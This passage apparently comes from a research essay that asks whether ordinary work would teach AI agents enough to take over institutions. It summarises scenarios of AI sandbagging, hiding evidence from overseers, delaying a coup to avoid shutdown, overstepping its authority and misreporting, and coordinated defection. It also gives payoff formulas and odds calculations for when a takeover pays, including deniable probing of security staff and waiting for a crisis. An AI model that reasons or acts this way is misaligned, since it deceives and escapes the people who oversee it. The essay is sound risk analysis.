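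By September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has its model Agent-4 doing its AI research and running its cybersecurity. Agent-4 is misaligned and quietly sabotages some of the research that might expose it. Its overseers notice that some of its safety work improves when they add random noise to copies of the model, which suggests that it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Up to this point, the story largely fits the knowledge-gap objection. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so in the race ending a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

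*AI 2027* is unusually specific about what Agent-5 knows and where it learned it. The model learns very fast and can read OpenBrain's internal messages and email, which together make it better at office politics than any group of people. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop the project and makes sure none appears. Its 400,000 copies share a memory bank. By December it is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, and within a few months its copies will collectively know "everything of consequence" in OpenBrain and the US government.

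Agent-5 uses this knowledge in ordinary ways. It might tell an official that a certain senator is interested in a proposal and could be worth working with. This is local knowledge in Hayek's sense, and Agent-5 has it because a senator asked for advice.

In 2028 the work spreads to the armed forces and to new industrial zones in the United States and China. Each country's AI convinces its generals that the other country is building terrible weapons, and the American commanders set aside their unease about removing people from decisions. In the factories, Agent-5 gives workers detailed construction instructions through their phones and glasses. The next year the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, and the public takes the agreement for a peace deal.

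Agent-5 could plausibly have attempted a coup as early as December 2027, but it holds back because people might still be able to shut it down. Consensus-1 waits until the middle of 2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By then it needs hardly any situated knowledge, because the AIs have already used what they knew about who wants what to get people's permission for the factories, the robots and the army.

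The story depends on Agent-5's superhuman learning ability as well as the access that deployment gives it. Anyone who doubts that a system could learn a whole government in a few months will doubt this part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that their story doesn't need superhuman persuasion, and would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the story more plausible, although a typical lobbyist has also spent years getting to know people.

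The claim about "everything of consequence" also depends on classified information somehow leaking to the rest of the collective. The copies of Agent-5 that handle this information run on separate, extra-secure machines, and OpenBrain has trained them to keep secrets. Copies that share an aim might manage without pooling their secrets, but then each would know only its own part of the government.

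### A defence ministry's supply agent

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect that an AI system has slipped out of human control, describes a hypothetical case inside a government department. A defence ministry hurries to install an AI system that runs military supplies, with little testing for weaknesses. It gives the system access to inventories, procurement, transport and budgets. The system pursues efficiency aggressively. It begins rerouting supplies according to its own view of the threats and buying things its commanders didn't intend. When anyone asks, it gives explanations that satisfy them.

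Over six months the supply chain comes to depend on these decisions, until nobody can easily overrule the system without disrupting operations. The ministry discovers the problem only in combat, when forward positions run short of supplies.

Bollinger and colleagues describe this agent as trying to succeed at its task. It never plots or defects, and the harm comes from the measure of success it was working towards. So the case illustrates access and dependence, and a misaligned agent in the same post would have both. The study doesn't cover what the agent would learn about the ministry, but it would presumably find out which depots overstate their stock and which units ask for twice what they need. From answering officers' questions, it would also learn which of them accept an explanation without checking it.

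An institution's dependence on an agent also reduces how much the agent has to learn. Bollinger and colleagues note that institutions adapt their processes to a system's outputs over time. After six months, part of the supply chain works as it does because the agent arranged it that way. The agent would not have to discover those arrangements, as a newcomer to the ministry would, because it made them.

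Bollinger and colleagues say the scenario needs no capability that AI systems don't already have. They compare it with an incident at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, when a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The incident shows how much access a company will give an agent. But it is poor evidence that agents get to know their workplaces, since an engineer who understood the workplace would be unlikely to delete the live system to fix a routine bug.

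Their account of how oversight weakens is more useful to the reply. As an agent proves its worth, its operators check its output less critically and lose track of what it has done. They gradually give it authority they never meant to give, so it can end up in charge without anyone at the ministry deciding that it should be.

### Where tacit knowledge comes in

An agent with access to a company's email could look up facts as it needed them, without learning them in advance. It could, for example, search ten years of messages for the deputy's name. But people write down only some of what they know, and Polanyi's examples were about the knowledge they leave unwritten. The takeover scenarios hardly mention tacit knowledge by name, and one of the few writers who do was discussing a different subject.

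In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel complains that AI companies throw away their most valuable data. Their models work in thousands of organisations and are "privy to so much tacit organization- and domain-specific knowledge". He means things like how an organisation fits together, how to get along with the people and systems in it, and what usually goes wrong. He argues that much of this knowledge can't come from anywhere else, since nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech won it.

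Patel also says that all this work currently adds very little knowledge to the models' weights. That counts against the premise that doing the work teaches the system, at least if the knowledge has to end up in the weights. He thinks this could change by the end of 2027. In his sketch, an AI works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If it gets a thumbs up, the underlying model absorbs what that copy learned, and everyone else's AI improves as well. The purchasing agent and a copy in a hospital would then each benefit from what the other had learned.

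Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar prediction in a remark quoted by the investment firm a16z. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager but doesn't know very much, and expects deployment to involve a period of learning by trial and error. Neither he nor Patel was writing about takeover, but their remarks show that people who follow or build the technology want AI to learn at work. The commercial reason is obvious. Patel says people often claim that a new employee takes six months or more to become worth the cost.

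If Sutskever is right, the knowledge-gap objection is weaker, because it relies on early mistakes to expose a rogue AI. An AI that learns on the job makes its beginner's mistakes while working for people who expect them, and who will correct it and explain how things are really done. When the purchasing agent sends a payment request straight to the finance director and gets no answer, somebody will probably tell it to try the deputy.

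This covers only the mistakes that come up on the job. Some steps in a takeover have no counterpart in purchasing, and an agent would still have to try those for the first time.

### A reason to defect

Knowing a company well doesn't give an AI system a reason to betray it, so the reply also depends on a separate argument that the systems would be misaligned. Christiano gives two such arguments in his talk.

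Developers reward a system according to results they can measure, and a system can sometimes do better by corrupting the measurement. It might flatter the person who grades it, write code that passes the tests without working properly, falsify logs, or tamper with a server so that nobody can reconstruct what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems together disempower people, after which nobody can give them a low score. Developers will punish the small offences they discover, which could teach a system either never to misbehave or only to avoid misbehaving in ways that people will discover. Christiano finds it unclear which lesson training would teach.

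A system could instead end up with some unrelated aim and behave well in training so that its developers won't change it. Christiano thinks both outcomes are plausible but puts their chances in the tens of percent. He also thinks that if the danger is real, experiments will probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

Cotra similarly argues that ordinary training would reward Alex for looking honest and obedient, which differs from being honest and obedient wherever its graders make mistakes. She reports that many researchers disagree and expect the methods that fix everyday faults in AI to fix this one too. A sceptic who agrees with them can accept all of the reply's claims about knowledge and still not worry, because they would expect the purchasing agent to know about the deputy and keep ordering castings.

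What a system learns at work isn't entirely separate from what it aims for. If developers keep training a system on the results of its work, as Cotra expects, it may learn from the feedback not only how the finance department operates but also how its supervisors check up on it.

### Why one insider is not enough

A single misaligned agent would not succeed in the world Christiano describes. Other AI systems would oppose it, tell people about it, or give people time to fix the problem. A takeover needs many systems to defect at about the same time, and defecting makes sense for each system only if enough others do too.

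Cotra's condition for when Alex acts can be written as a simple inequality. Let s be the value to a system of staying in line, w the value of a successful takeover, f the value of a failed attempt, and p the chance of success. Defecting pays when

p > (s − f) / (w − f)

Suppose, for illustration, that a system values staying in line at 1, a successful takeover at 3 and a failed attempt at 0. Attempting a takeover is then the better choice only if its probability of success, p, is above one third. Situated knowledge raises p because it helps the system avoid mistakes. But if the purchasing agent acts alone, p is close to zero however well it knows the manufacturer. With the same knowledge, the agent might put p well above one third if it expects thousands of other systems to join in.

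This gives two stable outcomes, which Christiano compares to the situation before a revolt or a coup. Either every system behaves because it expects the others to crush any rebel, or every system rebels because it expects the others to rebel too. A war could set off the shift to rebellion by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. A few systems might also start behaving strangely, making a loss of control look more likely and leading more systems to join. Or the systems could tell each other that it is time to rebel. As a joint takeover becomes easier, it takes fewer defectors to start one.

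AI systems might act together if their aims had the same faults. Many instances run on the same weights, so a fault in one model's aims will probably appear in all its copies, and developers who train their models in similar ways may produce similar faults. In *AI 2027*, even two models with different aims, from rival countries, strike a bargain against people. But in the same scenario, the monitor that catches Agent-4 is its predecessor, Agent-3, which is also misaligned but has no plan against anyone. A mixed population of systems like that would be much harder to organise into a revolt.

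A revolt by many AI insiders would largely avoid Hayek's problem. The knowledge-gap objection applies to a single planner that would have to know thousands of organisations. In Christiano's cascade, each system breaks or seizes its own small part of the world. The purchasing agent can deal with the manufacturer and the supply agent with the ministry without either knowing the other's business. Hayek wanted decisions left to the man on the spot, and in this scenario AI agents already hold those positions. Lee's hope that many specialised AIs are safer than one general one therefore depends on their not acting together, and they could act together without knowing each other's fields. They would still need to know when to start and whom to trust, however, and they may learn little about either from their jobs.

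All of this takes time. *What failure looks like* assumes that people have already put AI to work fairly widely, which Christiano says is less likely the faster AI improves. If progress is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. A system that defected at that point would know one company's staff, research and perhaps security, but little more than Lee's outsider about the army, the banks or the port.

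## The case that ordinary work teaches only part of what a takeover needs

A purchasing agent learns its own job and may also learn a lot about how its employer runs, but it never has to get past the employer's security staff and has nothing to do with the army. This suggests a position between the two sides, in which ordinary work gives agents situated knowledge but doesn't teach them everything a takeover requires. One argument for this position is that institutions keep their most decisive parts, especially their weapons, out of an agent's reach. The other is that an agent never gets to practise turning against the people it works for.

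### Weapons behind locks

Jake Steckler, a former company commander in US Army aviation, doubts that AI systems could overthrow a government by military force (*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, 2026). He grants for the sake of argument that an AI might want power, and asks where it would get the means. It could capture existing military weapons, build its own, or get the armed forces to stand down by threatening or persuading their leaders.

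Capturing the weapons looks very hard today. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, spread over some 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships and tens of thousands of tactical vehicles. Most of this equipment is physically secure, needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of his equipment, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

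An AI agent that manages military supplies might know which helicopters are short of parts and who signs for the fuel, but still have no way to start an engine. Even drones need people on the ground to switch on the small ones and load the larger ones onto catapults before they can fly.

An AI that waited for the army to automate might wait a long time, because armies change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, adds that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. It sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, including technical problems, a shortage of factories,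 military culture, and the need for commanders to approve the use of force.

One of its cases shows how little an AI at headquarters might learn about the units below. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the weather that an Apache could, so some units left theirs behind when they went to war. But the Army rewarded persistence, and junior officers had few ways to report that the idea wasn't working. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing papers in praise of the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. An AI that had read those papers would have believed in the Shadow, while the company commanders knew better. (An agent working in one of those companies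 would soon have found out too.)

Steckler argues that a takeover requires many unlikely things to happen together, over a period long enough for people to become more alert to the danger. He doesn't think any single obstacle is insurmountable. His argument covers only military force, however, and obstacles such as locked hangars would do little against an AI that relied on a new biological weapon.

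### What competition could change

Steckler is replying to Cotra and others. In *Could a company overpower nations*, Cotra compares future armies to police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Likewise, a country whose rivals have AI-run armies would need one too, and eventually every military would depend wholly on AI for its defence.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the competition argument in more detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They expect militaries to be cautious about systems that can fully replace soldiers. But they also expect millions of AI researchers to speed up weapons development so much that any country that holds back risks falling far behind. In a war, or under the threat of one, leaders may decide that poorly tested AI is the lesser evil. A coup also wouldn't require replacing the whole army with AI. Some coups have succeeded with just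 a few battalions because those battalions kept everyone else from intervening.

This weakens Steckler's argument from size, because seizing a capital doesn't require capturing 750 foreign bases. But Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to take power, such as a president or the head of an AI company. They already have legal authority, allies and years of experience with the institution. An AI acting alone would have to get these elsewhere. The three researchers also mention that an AI could instead help a human plotter first and turn on the plotter later.

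Ukraine offers some evidence about how far competition can speed things up, and it partly supports both sides. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. Steckler reports that it has cut this to as little as two weeks. But its drones still need human pilots because people outperform the autonomous systems available, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

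Relying on this for long would be rash, because many of the remaining obstacles are technical. Small drones can't carry much computing power, and their software has trouble telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one. Steckler accepts that sustained research may remove many of these limits. He also thinks that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most of his eight barriers, though factories and supply chains would still take time to build.

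Command might be easier to automate than combat. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre explains that armies have platoons, companies and battalions mainly because of the limits of human thinking. One commander can't give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. AI might be able to coordinate them directly, and faster than an enemy could respond, which would give generals a strong reason to use it. Nuclear weapons may be an exception. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that their use will always depend on human decisions about politics and war.

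Office software also spreads much faster than new weapons. The Pentagon's internal AI platform gained 1.7 million users in about six months, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Agents may therefore learn how an army operates long before they can make it fight.

If AI improves fast enough, this order matters less. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel as saying that the superintelligence Christiano thinks could arrive within a year would be "powerful enough to overthrow the government". Such a system would face an army much like the one Steckler served in. It couldn't fly the helicopters, so it would need a way to make them irrelevant. Slow military change makes the existing weapons hard to capture, but it would also leave people little time to prepare for anything else.

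### Why defection gets no practice

Even if an agent gets access to something decisive, it still has to defect. It has never done that before, and its work may have prepared it badly for it.

Everything the purchasing agent knows about the deputy in finance comes from dealings in which the deputy trusted it. The deputy approves its payments because they have always been in order. Once the agent turns against the company, the deputy stops approving anything, the castings supplier rings to ask what is going on, and the floor manager goes back to paper forms. Part of what the agent learned is then out of date, because it learned how these people behave towards a colleague and its defection has changed their behaviour.

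*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that successful commercial AI systems benefit from favourable institutional conditions that may be missing in war. The purchasing agent works under such conditions. Courts enforce its contracts, suppliers behave well because they want the next order, and the accounts show within a month or two whether it chose well. An agent fighting its employer would lose most of these supports at once.

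*A Closer Look at Before and After*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns that researchers can't rely on what they learn from an AI before it is able to betray them, because theories about a complicated system often go wrong the first time someone tries them in a fundamentally new environment. The same should be true of the AI's theories about people, which is awkward for those who expect a takeover. Both sides would be facing the real situation for the first time, although a very capable AI might have much better theories.

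A takeover can be divided roughly into six steps, and ordinary work would teach some of them far better than others:

| Step | Knowledge it needs | Does ordinary work teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | What customers will pay for and which partners are reliable | Yes, since many companies use agents for exactly this |
| Securing computing power | Who supplies it, how contracts and approvals work, and what keeps it running | Largely, for agents in AI companies and data centres |
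| Winning officials' trust | What each official wants, whom they listen to and what makes them suspicious | Largely, for agents that advise officials |
| Directing factories | How machines, workers and deliveries fit together and what usually goes wrong | Yes, for agents that run factories, though mainly for goods those factories already make |
| Disabling opposition | Who would resist, how soon they would notice and what they would do | Very little, except in police and military work |
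| Holding power afterwards | How people behave under a ruler they never accepted, and who keeps essential services going | Very little, since administrators mostly deal with people who accept the government |

Police and military work is an important exception. An agent that helps the police would learn how people hide, organise and resist, and an army's agent would learn how to defeat an enemy. But they would learn this with their own government's support. If an agent turned on that government, it would lose this support and face colleagues who know how the agent works.

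*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* challenges the idea that an AI needs practice, arguing that experience is useful only for finding out how an environment works. If you forgot tic-tac-toe and someone explained the rules again, you would see without playing a game that the centre is a good first move. By the same reasoning, an agent that understood people well enough could work out how they would respond to a revolt. Several commenters objected that rules this simple are rare outside mathematics and computing, and that everywhere else you need some contact with reality. The author replied that the contact needn't involve the task itself, and that in principle you could build a rocket correctly on the first try after small experiments on the physical laws involved.

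This seems right but incomplete, because the information still has to come from somewhere. For a revolt, some of it could come from history. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and presumably most of their leaders had never led one before. That is good evidence that a first attempt can work. But those leaders usually knew their fellow officers personally and had already commanded soldiers, and the figure excludes failed coups.

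More worryingly, the steps an AI has not practised might become easy because hardly anyone is left to resist. *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* describes an AI that waits until armies have replaced their soldiers with drones and factories have replaced their workers with robots, after which it could win in almost any way it liked. The race ending of *AI 2027* is similar. In these scenarios an AI needs little practice at disabling opposition, because it has already gained most of the control it needs by winning officials' trust. Both scenarios require the handover that Steckler considers unlikely, so the argument about practice depends partly on the argument about weapons.

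### A calculation with two weak steps

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a takeover needs all six steps, and an inexperienced AI has an independent 50% chance at each. The chance that it completes all six is

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Now suppose the AI works for several years, until its chance at each of the first four steps is 95%. The last two, disabling opposition and holding power, stay at 50%. Its overall chance rises to

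0.95⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 20%

But 50% may be far too high for something it has never tried. If each of the last two steps has only a 5% chance, the result is

0.95⁴ × 0.05² ≈ 0.2%

This is lower than the first figure, even though the AI now has years of experience.

Work still helps a great deal in relative terms, since raising the AI's chance at each of the four practised steps from 50% to 95% multiplies its overall chance by about 13, whatever its chances at the other two. But once the AI is good at those four, further improvement adds little. Perfect mastery of them would raise the overall chance only from 0.20% to 0.25%, whereas doubling the chance at each unpractised step, from 5% to 10%, would quadruple it. Two people could therefore agree about what agents learn at work and still disagree a hundredfold about the danger, if one puts the chance at each unpractised step at 50% and the other at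 5%.

Calculations like this can easily mislead, because almost any event looks unlikely if you split it into enough steps. They also cover only one route to power. An AI with several would have a better overall chance, and a route that avoided the two weak steps could add more to that chance than all the others.

The steps would probably not be independent either. An AI that had disabled all opposition would surely find it easier to hold on to power. If success at the fifth step raised its chance at the sixth from 5% to 50%, the overall figure would be about 2% instead of 0.2%. Both steps might depend on the same ability, such as predicting how people would react to an open revolt. If they always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be about 4%. It could never exceed 5%, however closely the steps were linked, because the AI would still have to succeed at its weakest step. Some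 links would lower the AI's chances. For instance, its success in taking over factories might prompt people to prepare their defences.

Repeated attempts would also raise the chance of a takeover. If each independent attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 2% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred would give about 18%. *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* relies on this effect when it warns that human control has to work every time, while the AI "only has to win once".

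But attempts would rarely be independent, because, as *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* points out, people might catch an AI attempting a takeover and use what they learn. A developer could withdraw the model, which would stop every instance under the developer's control and not just the one that rebelled. Repeated attempts help an AI most when nobody recognises them as attempts. An agent might learn something at little risk from a small, deniable test of how security staff respond, but it would only see their response to a small incident.

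An AI could also choose when to act. The 5% chance might apply only in normal times, and a war or a natural disaster could raise it considerably. If each unpractised step had a 40% chance of success during a crisis, the overall chance would be about 13% instead of 0.2%. An AI willing to wait would have that higher chance, unless people discovered its aims or replaced it with a newer model first.

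Even a 13% chance of success might not make an attempt worthwhile. The system in the earlier example of when defecting pays would rebel only if its chance of success were above one third. If the four practised steps each had a 95% chance of success, each of the other two would need about a 64% chance before the system acted. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk tend to assume a takeover would be very easy and possible in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to try becomes much more complicated.

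The AI would also have to estimate these chances itself, with little feedback on the steps it hadn't practised. It may keep working when it could have won if it underestimates them, or rebel and fail visibly, as predicted in the knowledge-gap objection, if it overestimates them. So the first systems to rebel may well be ones that overestimated their chances.

### Whether exercises would fill the gap

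Some kinds of work come closer to teaching the missing steps. Governments and companies plan for emergencies, hold war games and manage real crises, and they will probably want AI systems to help.

Emergency planning would teach an agent what people intend to do, including who takes charge when the usual managers can't be reached and which services have priority. But these are written procedures, which Caterpillar's engineers also had. An agent that knew only the plan might be as surprised as everyone else by what happens in an actual emergency.

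War games add opponents who think and adapt, and an agent could take part in a great many of them. But the players know that nobody will die, and the organisers decide in advance which moves work. If the exercise were about a rogue AI, though, the agent could hear officials explain how they would recognise one and what they would do next. Taking part would be much closer to practising defection than playing a game about an invasion, so organisers might reasonably prefer to hold such exercises without AI assistance.

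Real crises would probably teach the most. An agent that helped a city through a flood would see which officials panic, which orders people ignore and how many approvals they skip when rushed. It would learn practical skill, in Scott's sense, from people who had no time to pretend. But those people would want the agent's help, while people facing a takeover attempt would be trying to switch it off, and the agent would still have to guess how.

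There is little evidence on how well such practice carries over, and it comes from fields fairly different from AI takeover. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* uses the moon landing to show that people can get something complex right the first time if they first practice in similar settings where less is at stake. The same kind of preparation could help an AI. But the moon landing is a limited comparison, because the Moon doesn't respond to a landing attempt the way people would respond to a takeover attempt.

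Military experience is less encouraging, because enemies do respond. Steckler reports that the Switchblade, an American attack drone, performed poorly in Ukraine because its limited testing had not prepared it for sophisticated jamming. Other American companies did better by developing and testing their drones on the battlefield. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, tricks its training evidently hadn't covered. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, so future opponents may be even harder to prepare for.

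Human experts have similar trouble with a new but closely related task. Top Ukrainian pilots began training on American F-16 fighters soon after the United States agreed in May 2023 to send them. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and it took several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before Ukraine could fly them consistently and effectively. These pilots were experienced, had expert teachers, and could learn from each crash. A superhuman learner would presumably need less time, but it would have no one to teach it how to revolt and might not survive its first failed attempt.

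Indirect practice could still greatly improve an AI's odds. If exercises and emergencies raised its chance at each of the two weak steps from 5% to 20%, its overall chance in the illustrative calculation would rise from 0.2% to about 3%. Most of the benefit would come from a few unusual jobs, such as running a crisis centre or playing the enemy in an exercise about rogue AI, while an AI working as a purchasing agent might get none of it even after ten years.

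## How much AI agents learn from their work and keep

People remember some of a job without trying, but an AI agent whose weights stay fixed starts each task with no trace of the last one unless something outside the model has recorded it. A purchasing agent that has worked for a manufacturer for ten years may therefore not have kept ten years of experience. What it knows about the manufacturer, and which other instances could use that knowledge, depends on where the knowledge was stored.

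### Four places where a fact can end up

Job knowledge can be stored in the text the model is currently reading, the agent's own notes, the company's records or the model's weights. A single fact can pass through all four. Suppose a finance director signs whatever the deputy has already looked at, and the agent hasn't discovered this yet.

Suppose an agent sends a payment request to the director and gets no reply, and a colleague in accounts tells it to try the deputy. The colleague's message becomes part of the model's *context*, the text it reads while working on a task, which also includes its instructions and whatever it has looked up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in 2025 that recent models can hold from hundreds of pages to a couple of thousand in context. The agent can use the tip immediately, but another instance working on a different invoice at the same time doesn't have access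 to it.

Before it finishes, the agent writes a note to go to the deputy first for payments. This is *agent memory*, records outside the weights that an agent writes during its work and reads in later tasks. Tomorrow's instance can read the note and skip the wait, and staff can usually read it too. But Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, point out that such notes often mix a lesson with the client names and figures it came from. Removing the confidential part may then destroy the lesson.

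The company's records may contain the same fact, even if nobody stated it. In ten years of payment logs, the director's approval always arrives a few minutes after the deputy opens the file, and an agent that can search the logs could work out why. So deleting the agent's note doesn't remove the fact from the company's systems. Search software also copies documents, splits them into pieces and indexes them, and Ekelhart and colleagues warn that a company may no longer be able to list all the copies.

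Finally, somebody may *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on examples from the work. If hundreds of those examples show payment requests going to the deputy first and succeeding, the model will tend to write to the deputy first, even without a note telling it to. The weights contain no sentence about the deputy that somebody could find and delete. According to Ekelhart and colleagues, the methods for removing particular knowledge are approximate, hard to verify and liable to damage the model's other abilities. If the deputy retires, somebody can correct the note in a minute, but the fine-tuned model may keep writing to the deputy until somebody retrains it.

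| Where the knowledge is | How long it lasts | Which instances share it | Who can inspect or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in front of the model | Until the task ends, or the system cuts the text to make room | Only the one doing the task | Staff can read it if the system keeps a log |
| Agent memory | Until staff or the agent delete or overwrite it | Those that the company lets read the same notes | The company, and often the agent itself |
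| Company records | As long as the company keeps them | Any with permission to search them | The company, though copies may survive |
| Weights trained on work data | As long as anyone uses that version, and longer if a successor learns from it | All that run on that version | Nobody can reliably find or remove one fact, but whoever controls the weights can discard the whole version |

Ekelhart and colleagues trace a similar path with an example from customer support. A worker replaces a bad AI answer with a hardship exception that the company allows. The system logs the correction, a quality team turns it into a model answer, and engineers pair it with the bad answer to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the next assistant. At each step it becomes harder to tell whose judgement the company is using, or to remove it. The company can delete the adapter only as a whole.

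### Skills that spread through transcripts

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides good evidence that training on work records can capture skill. It studied a large software company whose support staff, mostly in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small American businesses by chat. An outside AI firm labelled past chats by whether the worker had solved the problem and how long that took, flagged those of workers whom the company rated as top performers, and fine-tuned a version of the language model GPT on them. The resulting assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use or ignore.

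Staff got the assistant at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, because the company had a limited budget and the AI firm could train only a few people at once. This let the economists compare workers who had it with workers who didn't, while adjusting for each person's usual performance and for busy months. They had 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom got the assistant. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced workers solved about 30% more. Those with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as people with more than six months' experience did without it. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

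Some of what the assistant passed on was probably tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. The top performers often asked more questions before diagnosing a problem, and they knew how to calm an angry customer. The model could learn these habits from examples, so nobody had to write them down as rules. After the rollout, weaker workers began to write more like the strong ones. Workers also learned some of the skill themselves, since those who had used the assistant still did better than before when the software broke down.

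The evidence that the gains came from the top workers' habits is indirect, however, and the assistant also linked to the company's technical documentation, which would help a beginner in any case. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, reports that AI assistance improved how staff dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. One possible explanation is that a helpful tone is easier to copy than skill at diagnosing problems.

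The software company's assistant also relied on engineers to choose the chats, label them and run the training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noticed that the top workers followed the assistant's suggestions more and more, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If the best people stop writing original answers, the next version of the model will have less to learn from.

### Agents that run shops

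The hope is that an agent in charge of a business will learn for itself. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted about a month and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model. Claudius lost money, and the staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

The second phase went much better. Claudius moved to newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also got software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising anything. Anthropic describes procedures like these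 as "a kind of institutional memory".

Most of that memory came from people, though. Anthropic's staff worked out what had gone wrong in the first phase and rewrote the instructions accordingly. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed, the results don't show how much Claudius gained from its own records. Claudius also remained a poor judge of people. It believed an employee who claimed, with no evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted to name Claudius's manager "Big Dawg".

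Andon Labs, the start-up that ran the project with Anthropic, has since moved on to full-sized shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs other agents responsible for buying, customers and deliveries, while people do the physical work. For one of the shops, Andon Market in San Francisco, the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a credit card and two employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

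Luna's main problem with memory was failing to check what it had saved. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after that, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By mid-August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit.

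The policy had been in storage the whole time. An agent can store a fact and never use it, because it first has to recognise that there is something to look up. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have surpassed, so the episode is better evidence of how agent memory fails than of how often the best agents fail now.

### Reusing past work

Several recent systems try to make old experience easier to find and use. One is PlugMem, a Microsoft research project described in Shivam's September 2026 overview, *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*. It extracts facts and reusable skills from an agent's history instead of storing whole conversations, because information can become harder to find as logs accumulate.

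Microsoft is also adding *procedural memory* to its service for building agents. The software searches past work for successful patterns, inefficient detours and missing steps, and turns them into procedures for when to use an approach and what to check. For the purchasing agent, one procedure might be to respond to a late shipment by ringing the floor manager, borrowing stock from the sister plant and dealing with the form afterwards. In Scott's terms, this would turn some *mētis* into *techne*. Microsoft has reported a modest gain so far, an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks.

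*Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents whose weights never change and which learn only from feedback after deployment. The experience they stored remained useful when it was moved between models, in both directions. A company could therefore replace the model behind its purchasing agent and keep most of what the old one had learned. The new model could also know about the deputy on its first day, whatever its aims.

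Google's Dream-RSI, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-RSI*, developed with two universities, lets an agent practise on its own history. The agent searches for better programs or mathematical constructions, a process that can take thousands of attempts. Dream-RSI works as follows:

1. The agent makes a series of attempts, many of which continue from an earlier one. The system saves each attempt with its score, so the whole search forms a tree.
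2. The system then uses the tree as a simulator. A different search strategy can choose which branches to follow, how many to follow at once and when to stop. The system looks up the recorded results instead of running the attempts again.
3. An agent rewrites the strategy several times, and the system tests every version on all the stored trees.
4. The best version goes back to real work, which produces another tree.

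If there are t stored trees, a strategy's score is its average over them:

V = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₜ) / t

Each Vᵢ is higher when the strategy finds good solutions in few attempts and runs many of those attempts in parallel. The current strategy is compared with the new ones, so the winner's average on the stored trees is at least as high as the current strategy's. The winner could still do worse on a new problem.

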